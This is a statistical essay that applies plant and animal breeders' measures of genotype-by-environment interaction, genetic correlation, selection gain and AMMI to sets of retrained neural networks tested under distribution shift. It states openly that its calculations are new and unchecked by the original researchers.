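The researchers who retrained these models published standard deviations and correlations, but they did not calculate interaction variance, r_g or the gain from selection. The calculations below are new and use their published figures. The researchers have not checked them, and several rest on assumptions that could be tested only with unpublished scores.

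### Fifty ResNets on pixelated photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on pixelated ones. The correlation between the two accuracies was too weak to distinguish from zero. The scale term in Robertson's formula is (0.11 − 2.4)² = 5.24, and if the correlation is exactly zero, the re-ranking term is 2 × 0.11 × 2.4 = 0.53. Scale then makes up 91% of the interaction variance and re-ranking only 9%, although a correlation of zero means that half of all pairs of models change order.

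Both statements are true because interaction variance depends on how much the gaps between models change, and a small gap can reverse without changing much. Suppose one model leads another by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs. The gap changes by 2.9 points if that model leads by 3 points on pixelated photographs, and by 3.1 if it trails by 3. The two cases contribute almost equally to the interaction variance, but the better model for pixelated photographs is different in each. Even if pixelation reversed the entire order and the correlation was −1, the formula would still attribute 83% of the interaction to scale.

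The split between scale and re-ranking also depends on the units. If we replace accuracy with the logarithm of the error rate, the re-ranking share rises to about 30%. With the logarithm of accuracy, it falls to about 2%. If we divide each score by the standard deviation of scores on the same test, the scale term vanishes and all of the interaction is re-ranking. None of these conversions changes the order of any two models on a test.

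For someone choosing a model, changes in ranking matter more than the variance shares. Among the ResNets, a large scale share only means that the models differ far more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. It isn't a sign that the best model stays best, as it could be for a farmer comparing wheat varieties. The correlation and the standard deviation on the shifted test are more useful to a developer. The correlation shows whether the ordinary test helps with the choice, and the standard deviation shows how much the choice matters.

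### When the first ranking is mostly noise

A correlation of zero has two possible explanations. The models may truly differ on ordinary photographs, with the better ones doing no better on pixelated photographs. Or the models may not truly differ on ordinary photographs, in which case there is no real order for pixelation to change, and r_g is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

The 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 that Jordan trained show how serious this problem is. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet had an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points and a real one of 0.034, so the reliability of their scores was about 0.08. The reliability for the 50 ResNet-50 models is not available, but their observed spread was nearly the same. If their reliability was also about 0.08, and that of the pixelated scores is close to 1, noise would multiply any true correlation by the square root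 of the ImageNet reliability, or about 0.29. Even if the models kept the same true order, the expected correlation between their scores would be only 0.29.

The 95% interval for 50 models is −0.28 to 0.28. Dividing both ends by 0.29 gives an interval for r_g of about −0.97 to 0.97, which excludes almost no possible values. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary scores are a poor guide to accuracy on pixelated photographs, but not that pixelation re-ranks the models.

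The correction can also produce impossible correlations, above 1. The 30 BiT models had a rank correlation of 0.47 between ordinary ImageNet and ObjectNet. If their ordinary ImageNet scores also had a reliability of 0.08, the corrected correlation would be about 1.6. Either those scores had a reliability of at least 0.22, or the observed correlation was too high by chance.

Researchers could narrow the interval for r_g by training more models or by using a larger ordinary test. With 1,000 models and the existing ImageNet test, an observed correlation of zero would give an interval of about −0.22 to 0.22. A larger test would increase the reliability. For Jordan's models, reliability would reach 0.5 with about 550,000 photographs and 0.8 with about 2.2 million, more than ImageNet's whole training set. At a reliability of 0.8, about 120 models would be enough for an interval of ±0.2, compared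 with about 1,160 on the existing test.

A larger test could also distinguish between the two explanations. If it showed real differences between the models on ordinary photographs, and the corrected correlation with pixelated accuracy stayed near zero, the models would be changing rank between the two kinds of image. If the estimated differences on ordinary photographs shrank towards zero as the test grew, the models would have no real ranking there to begin with.

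Researchers who keep the result for every photograph can estimate r_g more directly. Jordan shows that the real variance in accuracy equals the average covariance, across models, between errors on two different photographs. The photographs therefore play the same role as the sibling trout on each farm, and r_g is again C₁₂ / √(C₁₁ × C₂₂). C₁₁ is the average covariance between errors on two ordinary photographs, C₂₂ is the average for two pixelated ones, and C₁₂ is the average for one of each. If C₁₁ is close to zero, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. If C₁₁ is zero or negative, which can happen by chance, r_g can't be estimated.

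The pixelated test uses the same photographs as the ordinary test, so a model that happens to recognise a particular dog may recognise it in both versions. This would raise C₁₂ even if the model is no better at recognising dogs in general. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out pairs that come from the same original photograph, or by using a different half of the photographs for each test.

### Fifteen models that predict kidney injury

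For one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues published every model's scores, so we can calculate the breeders' measures without assuming a correlation. The models use hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained three designs of recurrent neural network, which process a record as a sequence of events, with five random seeds each.

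Hospital staff order many blood tests at fixed times for practical reasons, and order extra tests for patients they are worried about. A model that relies on these habits may fail in a hospital with different ones. The researchers therefore made two altered versions of the test records. One changed the recorded time of day, and the other also limited the laboratory results to a standard panel of seven measurements. The scores below, averaged over five seeds and four periods of the day, summarise how well a model identifies the patients who develop the injury. Higher is better.

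| Design | Original records | Changed times | Changed times, fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.65 | 34.87 | 33.70 |
| UGRNN | 35.57 | 35.20 | 34.35 |
| LSTM | 36.39 | 35.96 | 34.99 |

SRU and UGRNN perform about equally on the original records, with a gap of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.11 across seeds. On the most heavily altered records, UGRNN leads by 0.65 with a standard error of 0.16. This is the same touching pattern seen earlier between seeds, now between designs.

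Across all 15 models, the correlation between scores on the original records and the most heavily altered ones is 0.80. At this correlation, the formula in the trout section predicts that about 20% of pairs change order, and 22 of the 105 pairs do. Fourteen of those 22 consist of an SRU model and a UGRNN model.

The standard deviations on the two sets of records are similar, at 0.41 and 0.59, so the scale term is small and re-ranking makes up 76% of the interaction variance. That is about eight times the share among the ResNets, but a much smaller proportion of pairs change order, so a developer who compared the two shares would worry about the wrong set of models.

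Among models of the same design, the pooled correlation is 0.69, so ordinary scores may help to choose between seeds here, unlike for the ResNets. However, the altered records come from the same patients as the originals, so a model that by chance did well on certain patients may have scored higher on both sets. Only results for individual patients could show how much of the correlation this explains.

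### What a developer gains from each choice

A developer can estimate the value of selection without knowing r_g. In the breeders' formula for indirect selection, h₁ × r_g is the correlation between the measured score in the first environment and true performance in the second. If we call this correlation r, the formula becomes

gain = i × r × s₂

where s₂ is the standard deviation of true performance in the second environment. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so i is 2.25. For pixelated photographs, the expected gain is 2.25 × r × 2.4 points.

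Choosing the ResNet with the highest ordinary accuracy therefore gains nothing if r is 0, about 1.1 points if r is 0.2, and 1.5 points if r is 0.28, the upper end of the interval around zero. A developer who could choose using a noise-free test of pixelated photographs would gain 5.4 points.

The table compares four kinds of image damage. The last column applies when the developer chooses the model by its score on a different test, and those scores have a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy on images with that kind of damage.

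| Damage | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Gain from choosing on this damage | Gain from choosing on another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The gain for brightness could be as low as 0.3 points, because noise may account for up to half the variance there. D'Amour and colleagues also could not distinguish the correlations between different kinds of damage from zero. A developer who picks the best ResNet on pixelated photographs should therefore expect little or no benefit on photographs with altered contrast, and might choose one that is worse than average on them.

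The developer can gain more from testing the 50 ResNets on a few pixelated photographs than on many ordinary ones. With only 100 pixelated photographs, noise lowers the expected gain from 5.4 points, but it is still at least 2.8. With 1,000, it is at least 4.8. Testing on 50,000 ordinary photographs gives an expected gain of only 1.1 points when r is 0.2.

These gains are calculated on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. This can be checked against the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues tested on sentences with shared words. For the four types of sentence on which results varied, the means and standard deviations imply top scores of 62%, 86%, 68% and 83%. The actual top scores were 66%, 76%, 67% and 72%. The approximation is within about 4 points for two types and about 10 points too high for the other two.

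A developer needs r_g to decide whether a larger ordinary test is worth running. Suppose r is 0.2 because r_g is 0.7 and the reliability is 0.08. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would increase the expected gain on pixelated photographs from 1.1 to 3.4 points. If r_g is zero, no ordinary test would help, however large.

### Five pretraining runs

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned each of five pretrained BERT models 20 times, so they had five families of 20. Breeders calculate from such data how much members of the same family resemble each other. If the pretraining seed contributes a variance of V_P and everything else contributes V_F, the expected F statistic is roughly 1 + 20 × V_P/V_F. The pretraining seed's share of the total variance is then

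share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

Breeders double this share to estimate heritability from full siblings, because siblings share only half their genes on average. The share needs no doubling for language models, because all 20 members of a family started from the same pretrained weights.

| Measure | Share due to pretraining seed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matched test | 0.03 | 0 to 0.40 |
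| Accuracy, HANS | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.67 |
| Gender stereotypes, pronoun task | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Accuracy, word overlap | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.80 |
| Accuracy, negation | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| Accuracy, mismatched test | 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| Accuracy, spelling errors | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.91 |
| Accuracy, pronoun task | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.95 |

The intervals are wide because there are only five pretraining runs. The estimate for spelling errors is more than three times the estimate for HANS, but their intervals overlap from 0.27 to 0.67. The seed's share on the matched test could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The intervals also assume normally distributed effects and equal variances within families, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that their data probably don't meet the assumptions of an F test.

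More fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained models would hardly narrow the estimate. If the true share were 0.5, five pretrained models with 20 fine-tunings each would typically give an interval of about 0.24 to 0.90. Sellam and colleagues used 25 pretrained models with five fine-tunings each for their MultiBERTs. That design would narrow the interval to about 0.32 to 0.69 with only 25 more fine-tunings, but most of the added expense would come from pretraining 20 more models.

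Five families are also too few for a useful cross-environment correlation. The correlation between the families' average accuracies on HANS and on misspelled sentences, for example, would have to exceed 0.88 in absolute value to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

The shares do give a rough idea of how many times a developer needs to fine-tune each pretrained model to compare them. On the misspelled sentences, scores from one fine-tuning per model would have a reliability of about 0.55, and five would raise it to 0.86. On HANS, the reliability would be only 0.16 with one fine-tuning and about 0.50 with five. A poor HANS score from a single fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the pretrained model.

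### Comparison with existing statistics

Machine-learning researchers already use rank correlations to compare models' performance on different tests. D'Amour and colleagues report Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, so a change of units doesn't affect it. But without the scores' reliabilities, readers can't tell whether a low value reflects re-ranking or noise. D'Amour and colleagues use the correlation to check whether their set of near-optimal models is too broad. A strong correlation would suggest that it is, but a weak one wouldn't rule this out, because the ordinary test may have been too small to detect real differences between the models.

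The correction for noise makes almost no difference for the varied collections of models that Miller and colleagues studied. If ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and noise of about 0.1 points, its reliability is above 0.999. The observed correlation is then a good estimate of r_g, provided the shifted test is also large enough.

Some researchers measure robustness as a model's distance above or below the accuracy line. This separates robustness from general performance, which is useful when ordinary accuracies differ widely, but it adds very little for the 50 ResNets. If the line has a slope of 1, the accuracies it predicts on pixelated photographs have a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, compared with 2.4 for the actual accuracies. A model's distance from the line is therefore almost the same as its accuracy on pixelated photographs minus a constant.

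Mixed models, which estimate the variances of several random effects at once, are common in genetics and have some uses in machine learning. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) uses one to train a predictor on data from several environments. In its example, hospitals apply different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. Each hospital has a random intercept that makes the diagnosis more or less likely for all its patients. The method estimates how much these intercepts vary and averages over them when it predicts for a new hospital.

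Slavutsky and Blei address training one predictor, not comparing retrained ones. If a researcher analysed the scores of many retrained models with only a random intercept for each environment, the intercept would shift all the scores in that environment equally, and the models' reaction norms would be parallel. To include G×E, the analysis would also need an effect for each combination of model and environment. With a result for every photograph, it could then estimate the noise, the real variances and r_g together, as the multivariate model did for the trout.

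Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, also works with individual answers. In a common version, each test-taker has one ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Researchers can treat trained models as the test-takers. But if all the discriminations are positive, a model with more ability has a better chance on every question and therefore a higher expected score on every test, so this version rules out rank reversals by assumption. To detect them, a researcher has to allow more than one ability, or questions on which more able models do worse.

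### Finlay–Wilkinson regression and AMMI

Plant breeders often have results from many environments, and two of their methods would suit a table of models and test sets. One is Finlay–Wilkinson regression, which fits a straight line to each genotype's yield against the average yield of all genotypes in each environment. A genotype with a slope of 1 follows the average, while one with a steeper slope gains more in good environments and loses more in bad ones. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (2025) traces the method to work by Stringfield and Salter in 1934 and by Yates and Cochran in 1938. Waters and colleagues used a version of it for their barley trials.

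No published work appears to apply Finlay–Wilkinson regression to machine-learning models and test sets, although someone may have used equivalent mathematics under another name. Miller and colleagues' accuracy line is closely related. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, they fit a line relating two columns, while a breeder would fit a line for each row against the column averages.

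The slopes for the three kidney model designs are 1.26 for SRU, 0.81 for UGRNN and 0.93 for LSTM. When the average score falls by one point, SRU loses about 1.26 points and UGRNN only 0.81. Lines with these slopes account for 93% of the interaction between designs and sets of records. UGRNN is the most stable design, but LSTM has the highest score on all three sets. There are only three sets of records, all from the same patients, so the slopes don't show how any design would respond to another kind of change.

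The accuracies of the 50 ResNets can't all be straight-line functions of the average accuracy on each test. If they were, the variance between models could not be higher in the middle of the range than at both ends. But the standard deviation between models is 0.8 points on photographs with altered contrast (average accuracy 9.1%), 2.4 points on pixelated ones (19.7%) and 0.11 points on ordinary ones (75.9%). The difficulty of a test therefore doesn't determine how far retrained models diverge on it.

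AMMI (additive main effects and multiplicative interaction) doesn't require the environments to lie along one scale. It first estimates the average effects of genotypes and environments, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the strongest shared patterns, to the interaction that remains (*Significance and Stability Analysis of Genotype-Environment Interaction using GxEStat*, 2026). A related method, GGE, analyses the genotypes' average effects together with the interaction. AMMI doesn't appear to have been applied to models and test sets in published work either.

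With many models and tests, these methods could find groups of tests that rank models in similar ways. For example, they might show that one set of models does well on several kinds of blur but badly on sketches. A matrix of correlations between tests contains some of the same information, but AMMI also shows which models produce each pattern.

Pixelation contributes 82% of the total variance between the ResNets across the ordinary test and the four kinds of damage, so the first component from GGE would mostly reproduce accuracy on pixelated photographs. A researcher can prevent this by first dividing the scores on each test by their standard deviation. If the scores on the five tests are truly uncorrelated, there is then no shared pattern to find, but with 50 models, chance alone would still make the first component account for roughly 30% of the variance instead of an even share of 20%.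 To check for this, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the scores among the models, separately for each test, and rerun the analysis to see how often the first component is as large as the real one.

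## Where trained models differ from genotypes

The calculations in the previous section treated each trained model as a genotype and each test set as an environment. The breeders' formulas produce a number even when this comparison is unsound, so researchers who use them need to know where it fails.

### Weights, seed or training procedure

*Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* defines an organism's phenotype as its observable characteristics, which depend on both its genotype and its environment. A trained model's behaviour is clearly its phenotype, but its genotype could be its final weights, its random seed or the whole training procedure.

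This choice determines how much of the variation counts as genetic. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each, and the same 430 scores give three different answers:

| Genotype | Number of genotypes | Genetic standard deviation | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 430 | 0.042 | test noise only |
| Pretraining seed | 43 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
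| Training procedure | 1 | none | 0.042 |

The random seed is the weakest candidate for a counterpart to the genotype. Models trained with seeds 41 and 42 are no more alike than models trained with seeds 41 and 9,000, and a seed's effect in one network design doesn't predict its effect in another. A seed therefore identifies a training run but doesn't correspond to a particular trait in the model.

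Biologists use weights as the genotype in some models. Espinosa-Soto, Martin and Wagner (2010), in *Phenotypic robustness can increase phenotypic variability after non-genetic perturbations*, simulated circuits of genes that switch each other on and off. The genotype is a table of weights, and the phenotype is the stable pattern of active and inactive genes. Suppose genes 1 and 2 are normally active, with a value of 1 each, and gene 3 is active if the weighted sum of their values is positive. One circuit has weights of 1 and −0.5, and another has −0.5 and 1. Both sums are 0.5, so gene 3 is active in both. If a disturbance makes gene 2 inactive, with a value of −1, the sums become 1.5 and −1.5, and gene 3 stays active only in the first circuit.

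*Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (2022) claims that machine learning has no analogue of cryptic genetic variation, because neutral weights tend to be eliminated. The retrained ResNets are evidence against this, since they tied on ordinary photographs but differed widely on pixelated ones. Models can have hidden differences without neutral weights, because they can rely on different features that are equally useful in training.

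The training procedure is the natural unit for comparing methods. *The Genomic Code* (2024) points out that each new machine-learning model starts from random weights, whereas an organism inherits a genome that evolution has already shaped. When a developer trains a new version from scratch, only the procedure carries over. To measure variance between procedures, a researcher needs to train models with several procedures, using several seeds for each, as in the kidney-injury experiment with three network designs.

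### Exact copies

If the final weights are treated as the genotype, a developer can copy them exactly and test them in every environment. The developer can then estimate r_g without relatives or a pedigree, correcting only for the limited size of the test sets.

Noise also has different sources in plants and models. A botanist can reduce it by planting more cuttings of the same plant. Two copies of a classifier normally produce the same output for the same photograph, so only new photographs add information. Researchers can also test every model on exactly the same photographs, whereas each plant grows in its own patch of soil.

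Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, however. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) note that different hardware, or storing numbers less precisely to save memory, can change the choices of an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards, even if training has not changed its weights. A developer who tests a model at full precision and deploys it at lower precision therefore has to count the change in precision as part of either the environment or the genotype.

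Agents, like animals, also influence which situations they encounter. Saltz and colleagues describe butterflies whose body shape suited them to long flights but which settled on a narrow range of hosts. Less mobile butterflies encountered a broader range, although researchers had expected the opposite. An agent that avoids difficult situations could seem robust to them. Saltz and colleagues recommend measuring what each individual actually experienced, which for an agent means recording the situations it encountered during the test.

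### Growing up in an environment or only taking a test there

The yarrow cuttings grew in the gardens where the botanists measured them, so each garden affected how tall the plants became. A classifier tested on pixelated photographs has already been trained on ordinary ones, and the test only measures how well it classifies the new photographs. Cooper and Zubek's rat experiment had both kinds of environment, because the cages affected how the rats developed and the maze was used to test them afterward. Testing a frozen model on pixelated photographs is like testing normally reared rats in a different maze.

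The formula for r_g works in either case, because Falconer's method treats performance in two environments as two traits. But when models are frozen, every difference between them on the shifted test was already present when training ended, so their ranking doesn't show which would be best after further training on pixelated photographs.

If the pretrained weights are the genotype, fine-tuning is a closer counterpart to growing up in an environment. A researcher can fine-tune one copy of each pretrained model on clear photographs and another on blurred ones, much as the botanists planted cuttings in each garden. Testing both copies on both kinds of photograph then separates the effect of the training environment from the effect of the test environment.

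Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to reach a target on a grid, using three learning methods (DQN, A2C and PPO). After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one part of the task and let the agents continue learning. The table gives average success rates over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
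| After obstacles start to move | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| After the agent's view shifts by one cell | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The ranking stays the same when the obstacles move and reverses completely when the view shifts. But each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs. PPO also improved after a different change, which suggests it hadn't finished learning before that change.

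The researchers tried to separate the immediate effect of a change from later recovery. All the immediate effects they report lie between −0.020 and 0.004, but they measured success as a running average over 50 episodes, which a single episode can move by at most 0.02. The small effects therefore don't show that the agents coped well at first.

If the final weights are the genotype, fine-tuning changes the genotype. Learning from context is closer to a genotype's response to its environment, because a language model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare learning from context to water fleas growing a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators, and compare changes to the weights to evolution.

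In one experiment, small transformers learned to assign one of two labels to handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, one of which showed the same character as the one to be labelled. A model could copy that example's label or use a label stored in its weights. Models relied on the prompt when labels changed often during training and the prompts were reliable, and generally relied on their weights when labels were stable.

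If the labels never change and the prompts are always right, both strategies give the correct answer, so ordinary accuracy can't show which one a model uses. Ku and colleagues therefore tested the models with prompts that contradicted the current labels, and the models still strongly preferred the prompt. In biology, by contrast, organisms are expected to lose flexibility in stable surroundings because maintaining it lowers their fitness. The prompt is therefore part of the environment for a model that learns from context, and a researcher who gives two models different prompts can't attribute the difference in their scores to the models alone.

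### Recombining good runs

Breeders who cross two good parents rely on the effects of genes adding up. Each offspring receives half of each parent's genes in a new combination, so an advantage that depended on the old combination tends to disappear. An animal's breeding value includes only the additive effects of its genes, which the animal can pass on reliably. Narrow-sense heritability, h², is the share of the observed variance in a trait that comes from breeding values. Broad-sense heritability, H², also includes the variance that comes from particular combinations of genes.

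If the chosen parents exceed the average by S, their offspring should exceed it by

expected gain = h² × S

Clones keep the whole combination, so their expected gain is H² × S.

Yang and Park's experiment, which recombined starting weights and data orders, can be roughly compared to breeding. Suppose a run's true score is the average plus an effect of its starting weights, an effect of its data order and an effect of their particular combination. The first two effects correspond to breeding values. If two runs each score S above the average, a new run that takes its starting weights from one and its data order from the other is expected to score h² × S above the average.

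The ten runs' original scores did not predict the results of new combinations, so the best estimate of h² is about zero. H² was about 0.74 in the random sample of 43 pretrained models. If a pretrained model scores 0.20 above average after one fine-tuning, a developer who fine-tunes another copy can expect it to score about 0.15 above average. The developer can expect no gain from combining the model's starting weights with the data order of another good run.

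The individual scores fit this estimate. The best of the ten runs originally scored 0.41, but runs with its starting weights and other data orders averaged 0.15, and runs with its data order and other starting weights averaged 0.18. About 16% of the 90 recombinations passed the threshold for generalization, compared with 22% of the original 278 runs, so recombining runs worked no better than starting again with new seeds.

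However, ten runs can't rule out a moderate h². If the two effects were equally large and purely additive, each correlation should be about 0.5, and values as low as the observed −0.12 and 0.02 would each occur less than one time in ten.

Yang and Park see the result as evidence of an interaction between starting weights and data order, but it could have a simpler explanation. Jordan's classifiers diverged after a tiny change to one weight, so a new data order may just be another disturbance that changes the course of training. A researcher could test this by repeating a good run with one starting weight changed by 0.1%. If the run's advantage disappeared, H² would apply to the finished weights but not to the combination of starting weights and data order that produced them.

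Developers can also transfer a model's internal representation to another model. Yang and Park transferred representations from 274 teacher models to the same poorly performing model. Its scores after the transfers had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores the teachers had achieved when fine-tuning penalized changes to their representations. In a smaller test with 29 teachers and three recipients, the teachers ranked fairly similarly for every recipient, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.61.

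A teacher's average effect on its recipients resembles a breeding value, which breeders can estimate from an animal's offspring. But the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict this effect: the correlation was −0.21, not distinguishable from zero with 29 teachers. A developer who chose teachers by those scores would have had no reason to expect better recipients.

### Environments without an order

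Saltz and colleagues distinguish discrete environments, continuous ones such as temperature, and random ones such as years. Most collections of test sets are discrete. Trials at 10 and 20°C give some information about 15°C, but there is no comparable midpoint between a blurred photograph and a sketch. Without a continuous scale, a researcher has to estimate r_g separately for each pair of tests, which means 10 correlations for five tests and 190 for twenty. A random sample of the conditions a model will meet would allow researchers to estimate the average interaction, as a random sample of years does, but they rarely choose test sets this way.

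Wibowo and colleagues sort shifts in reinforcement learning by whether they change the agent's starting situation, what it observes, how its system carries out its choices, how the surroundings respond or how it earns rewards. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two methods of controlling a robotic hand, which they took from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes. The colour changes alter the starting situation, and the camera changes alter what the agent observes.

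| Method | Training | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |

The two methods perform similarly in training and under both easy changes. PIE-G is much better under the hard colour change, and SGQN is much better under the hard camera change. A developer who tested only colour changes would have chosen the worse method for a moved camera. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published graphs and did not test the differences for significance, but the gaps under the hard changes are large (28 and 35 points).

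Knowing the source of a shift isn't enough to order environments either. In a driving simulator, the taxonomy classifies both new weather and new road layouts as changes to the starting situation. Of two methods tested there, SVEA scored 98 in easy weather but only 3.3 on new roads, while DrQ scored 32 in easy weather and 16 on new roads. Numerical settings aren't comparable across sources. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to observations reduced a simulated runner's score from 5,751 to 901, but adding it to actions reduced the score only to 3,790.

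Some shifts don't show up in the inputs. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored. Its first image still shows "left" 70% of the time, so someone monitoring the inputs would find no change until the agent moved.

Genetics has a similar problem, because an environment combines many conditions and biologists often don't know which one matters, as with the trout farms. Even when they do know, results predict poorly outside the tested range. A trial at 10 to 20°C, for example, gives little information about 35°C.

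### One run of each leading model

Developers of leading models usually release the result of one full training run. A researcher can test that model on many datasets and draw its reaction norm, with one point for each dataset. Testing it on more datasets adds points but doesn't show how another run would have performed. The variance between runs can't be estimated from a single run, because the formula for sample variance divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero.

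A user who receives an exact copy of the model may need only that model's reaction norm. Someone who wants to credit the training method, or predict the next run, also needs the variance among runs. Suppose two developers' models differ by 5 points on pixelated photographs, and runs of each method vary as much as the ResNets did, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even if the methods were equally good, one run of each would differ by at least 5 points about 14% of the time.

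Estimating the standard deviation of scores across runs takes at least two runs, and two give only a very imprecise estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With five runs, the range is 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

Substitutes that take less compute than repeating the full training leave out part of the variation. Fine-tuning one pretrained model repeatedly would have given a standard deviation of about 0.021 in Yang and Park's random sample, half of the 0.042 among all the models. Intermediate versions saved during one run aren't independent replicates either. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 models from an earlier point in pretraining, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the finished versions. Researchers can repeat the full training of smaller models, as Madaan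 and colleagues did with ten models of 7 billion weights, but the variance may differ at other sizes. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the differences they found between pretraining seeds also occur in larger models.
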